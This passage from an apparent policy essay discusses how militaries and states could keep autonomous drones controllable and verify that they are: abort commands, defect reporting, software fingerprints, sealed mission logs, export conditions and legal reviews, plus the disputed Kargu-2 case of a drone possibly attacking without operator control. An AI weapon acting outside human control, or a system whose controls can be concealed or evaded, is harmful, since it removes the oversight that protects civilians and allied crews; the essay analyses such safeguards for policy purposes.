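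The memorandum does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". This is close to the idea of controllability used for weapons, but it omits limits set beforehand and has no requirement about timing, so a drone that accepted corrections only after landing might satisfy it.

A contract should therefore treat the two powers separately. The abort command must work without the supplier's servers, so that neither a dispute nor a network failure can disable it. If the supplier discovers a dangerous fault, it should have to tell the military immediately, and the military should be able to ground every affected drone itself. This would keep most of the safety benefit of a kill switch without letting the supplier decide when the military can fight.

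The termination rule could lead a company that fears losing its contract to tell its engineers not to object at design reviews, even though they are among the few people able to spot a missing safeguard early. The company could defend such objections by pointing out that the memorandum itself demands reliable and controllable systems. A clause saying that reporting a defect to the buyer's testers is never grounds for termination would give clearer protection.

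Congress may also find it harder to question suppliers directly. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order of 20 November 2026 requires federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials consider privileged.

### Checks between states

Other states have much less access than a buyer, and what they need to check may not be visible. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a gun barrel, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and an update can change that software overnight.

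A drone's appearance or wreckage may not show whether it was operating autonomously or under human control. For example, a 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone's use in Libya to attack convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. Just Security notes that some analysts concluded the drone had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strike missions.

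States seem to have little experience checking whether autonomous weapons meet design rules, so judgments about possible methods rest mostly on reasoning.

| Method | What it would reveal | What it could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test results | Which requirements a state tests, and how often crews succeed | Failed trials, easy scenarios, the conditions in which control breaks down |
| Demonstrations | That the weapon can obey a limit or an abort command | Whether weapons in service run the same software |
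| Sealed logs | Whether anyone changed a record after an attack | The contents until the state opens them, and events that the weapon never recorded |
| Export conditions | The limits and interface of the version sold | The version the exporter keeps, and changes the buyer makes later |
| Peer review of legal reviews | What lawyers asked, and whether they saw evidence from crews | Classified performance, and reviews that the state doesn't share |

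**Shared test results** would be the easiest to provide. A state could report that crews stopped all 59 wrong attacks in a test, and describe the crews and the link. But the most informative results are also the most dangerous to publish. If crews often fail when smoke and jamming coincide, an enemy could exploit that. States would probably remove those results, so other governments would see only how crews performed in favourable conditions.

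Demonstrations are harder to fake, especially if the visitors choose when to send the abort command. To check that weapons in service run the same software, visitors could record its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if any part of the program does. They could later compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a drone chosen at random. But they would have to trust the equipment that reads the fingerprint, and every legitimate update would change the fingerprint. Allies might accept such visits, but rivals probably wouldn't.

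**Sealed logs** use the same technique. After each mission, the control station would calculate a fingerprint of its log and send only that to a neutral body, while the state kept the log secret. If a strike was later found to have killed civilians, the state could open the log to investigators, who would recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one on file. A match would show that nobody had altered the log since the state sealed it, but not that the sensors were right or that the weapon had recorded everything. Numbering the missions would help reveal missing logs, although the state could still refuse to open an embarrassing one.

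**Export conditions** have an advantage because the buyer holds the weapon and can test it. An exporter could require a timer, an area limit, crew training and a log, and refuse spare parts or updates to buyers who dropped them. It might also want to build in a remote lock, but a foreign government could then disable the buyer's weapons in a war, which is the risk the American memorandum forbids. Buyers would accept conditions on training and logs more readily than a lock.

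**Peer review of legal reviews** could start with methods rather than particular weapons. Lawyers from several states could assess the same fictional drone and compare the evidence each would require. If one delegation asked for crew trials and another accepted the manufacturer's description, they would see the difference without revealing any secrets. Allies could then exchange edited reviews of real weapons.

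None of the five methods requires a state to hand over source code, which Türkiye has refused to do. Allies who fight together are probably the most realistic place to start, because one ally's weapon can kill another's crew, as happened with the British Tornado. An ally could ask to see the results of crew trials before agreeing to fly its aircraft near another country's automated air defences.
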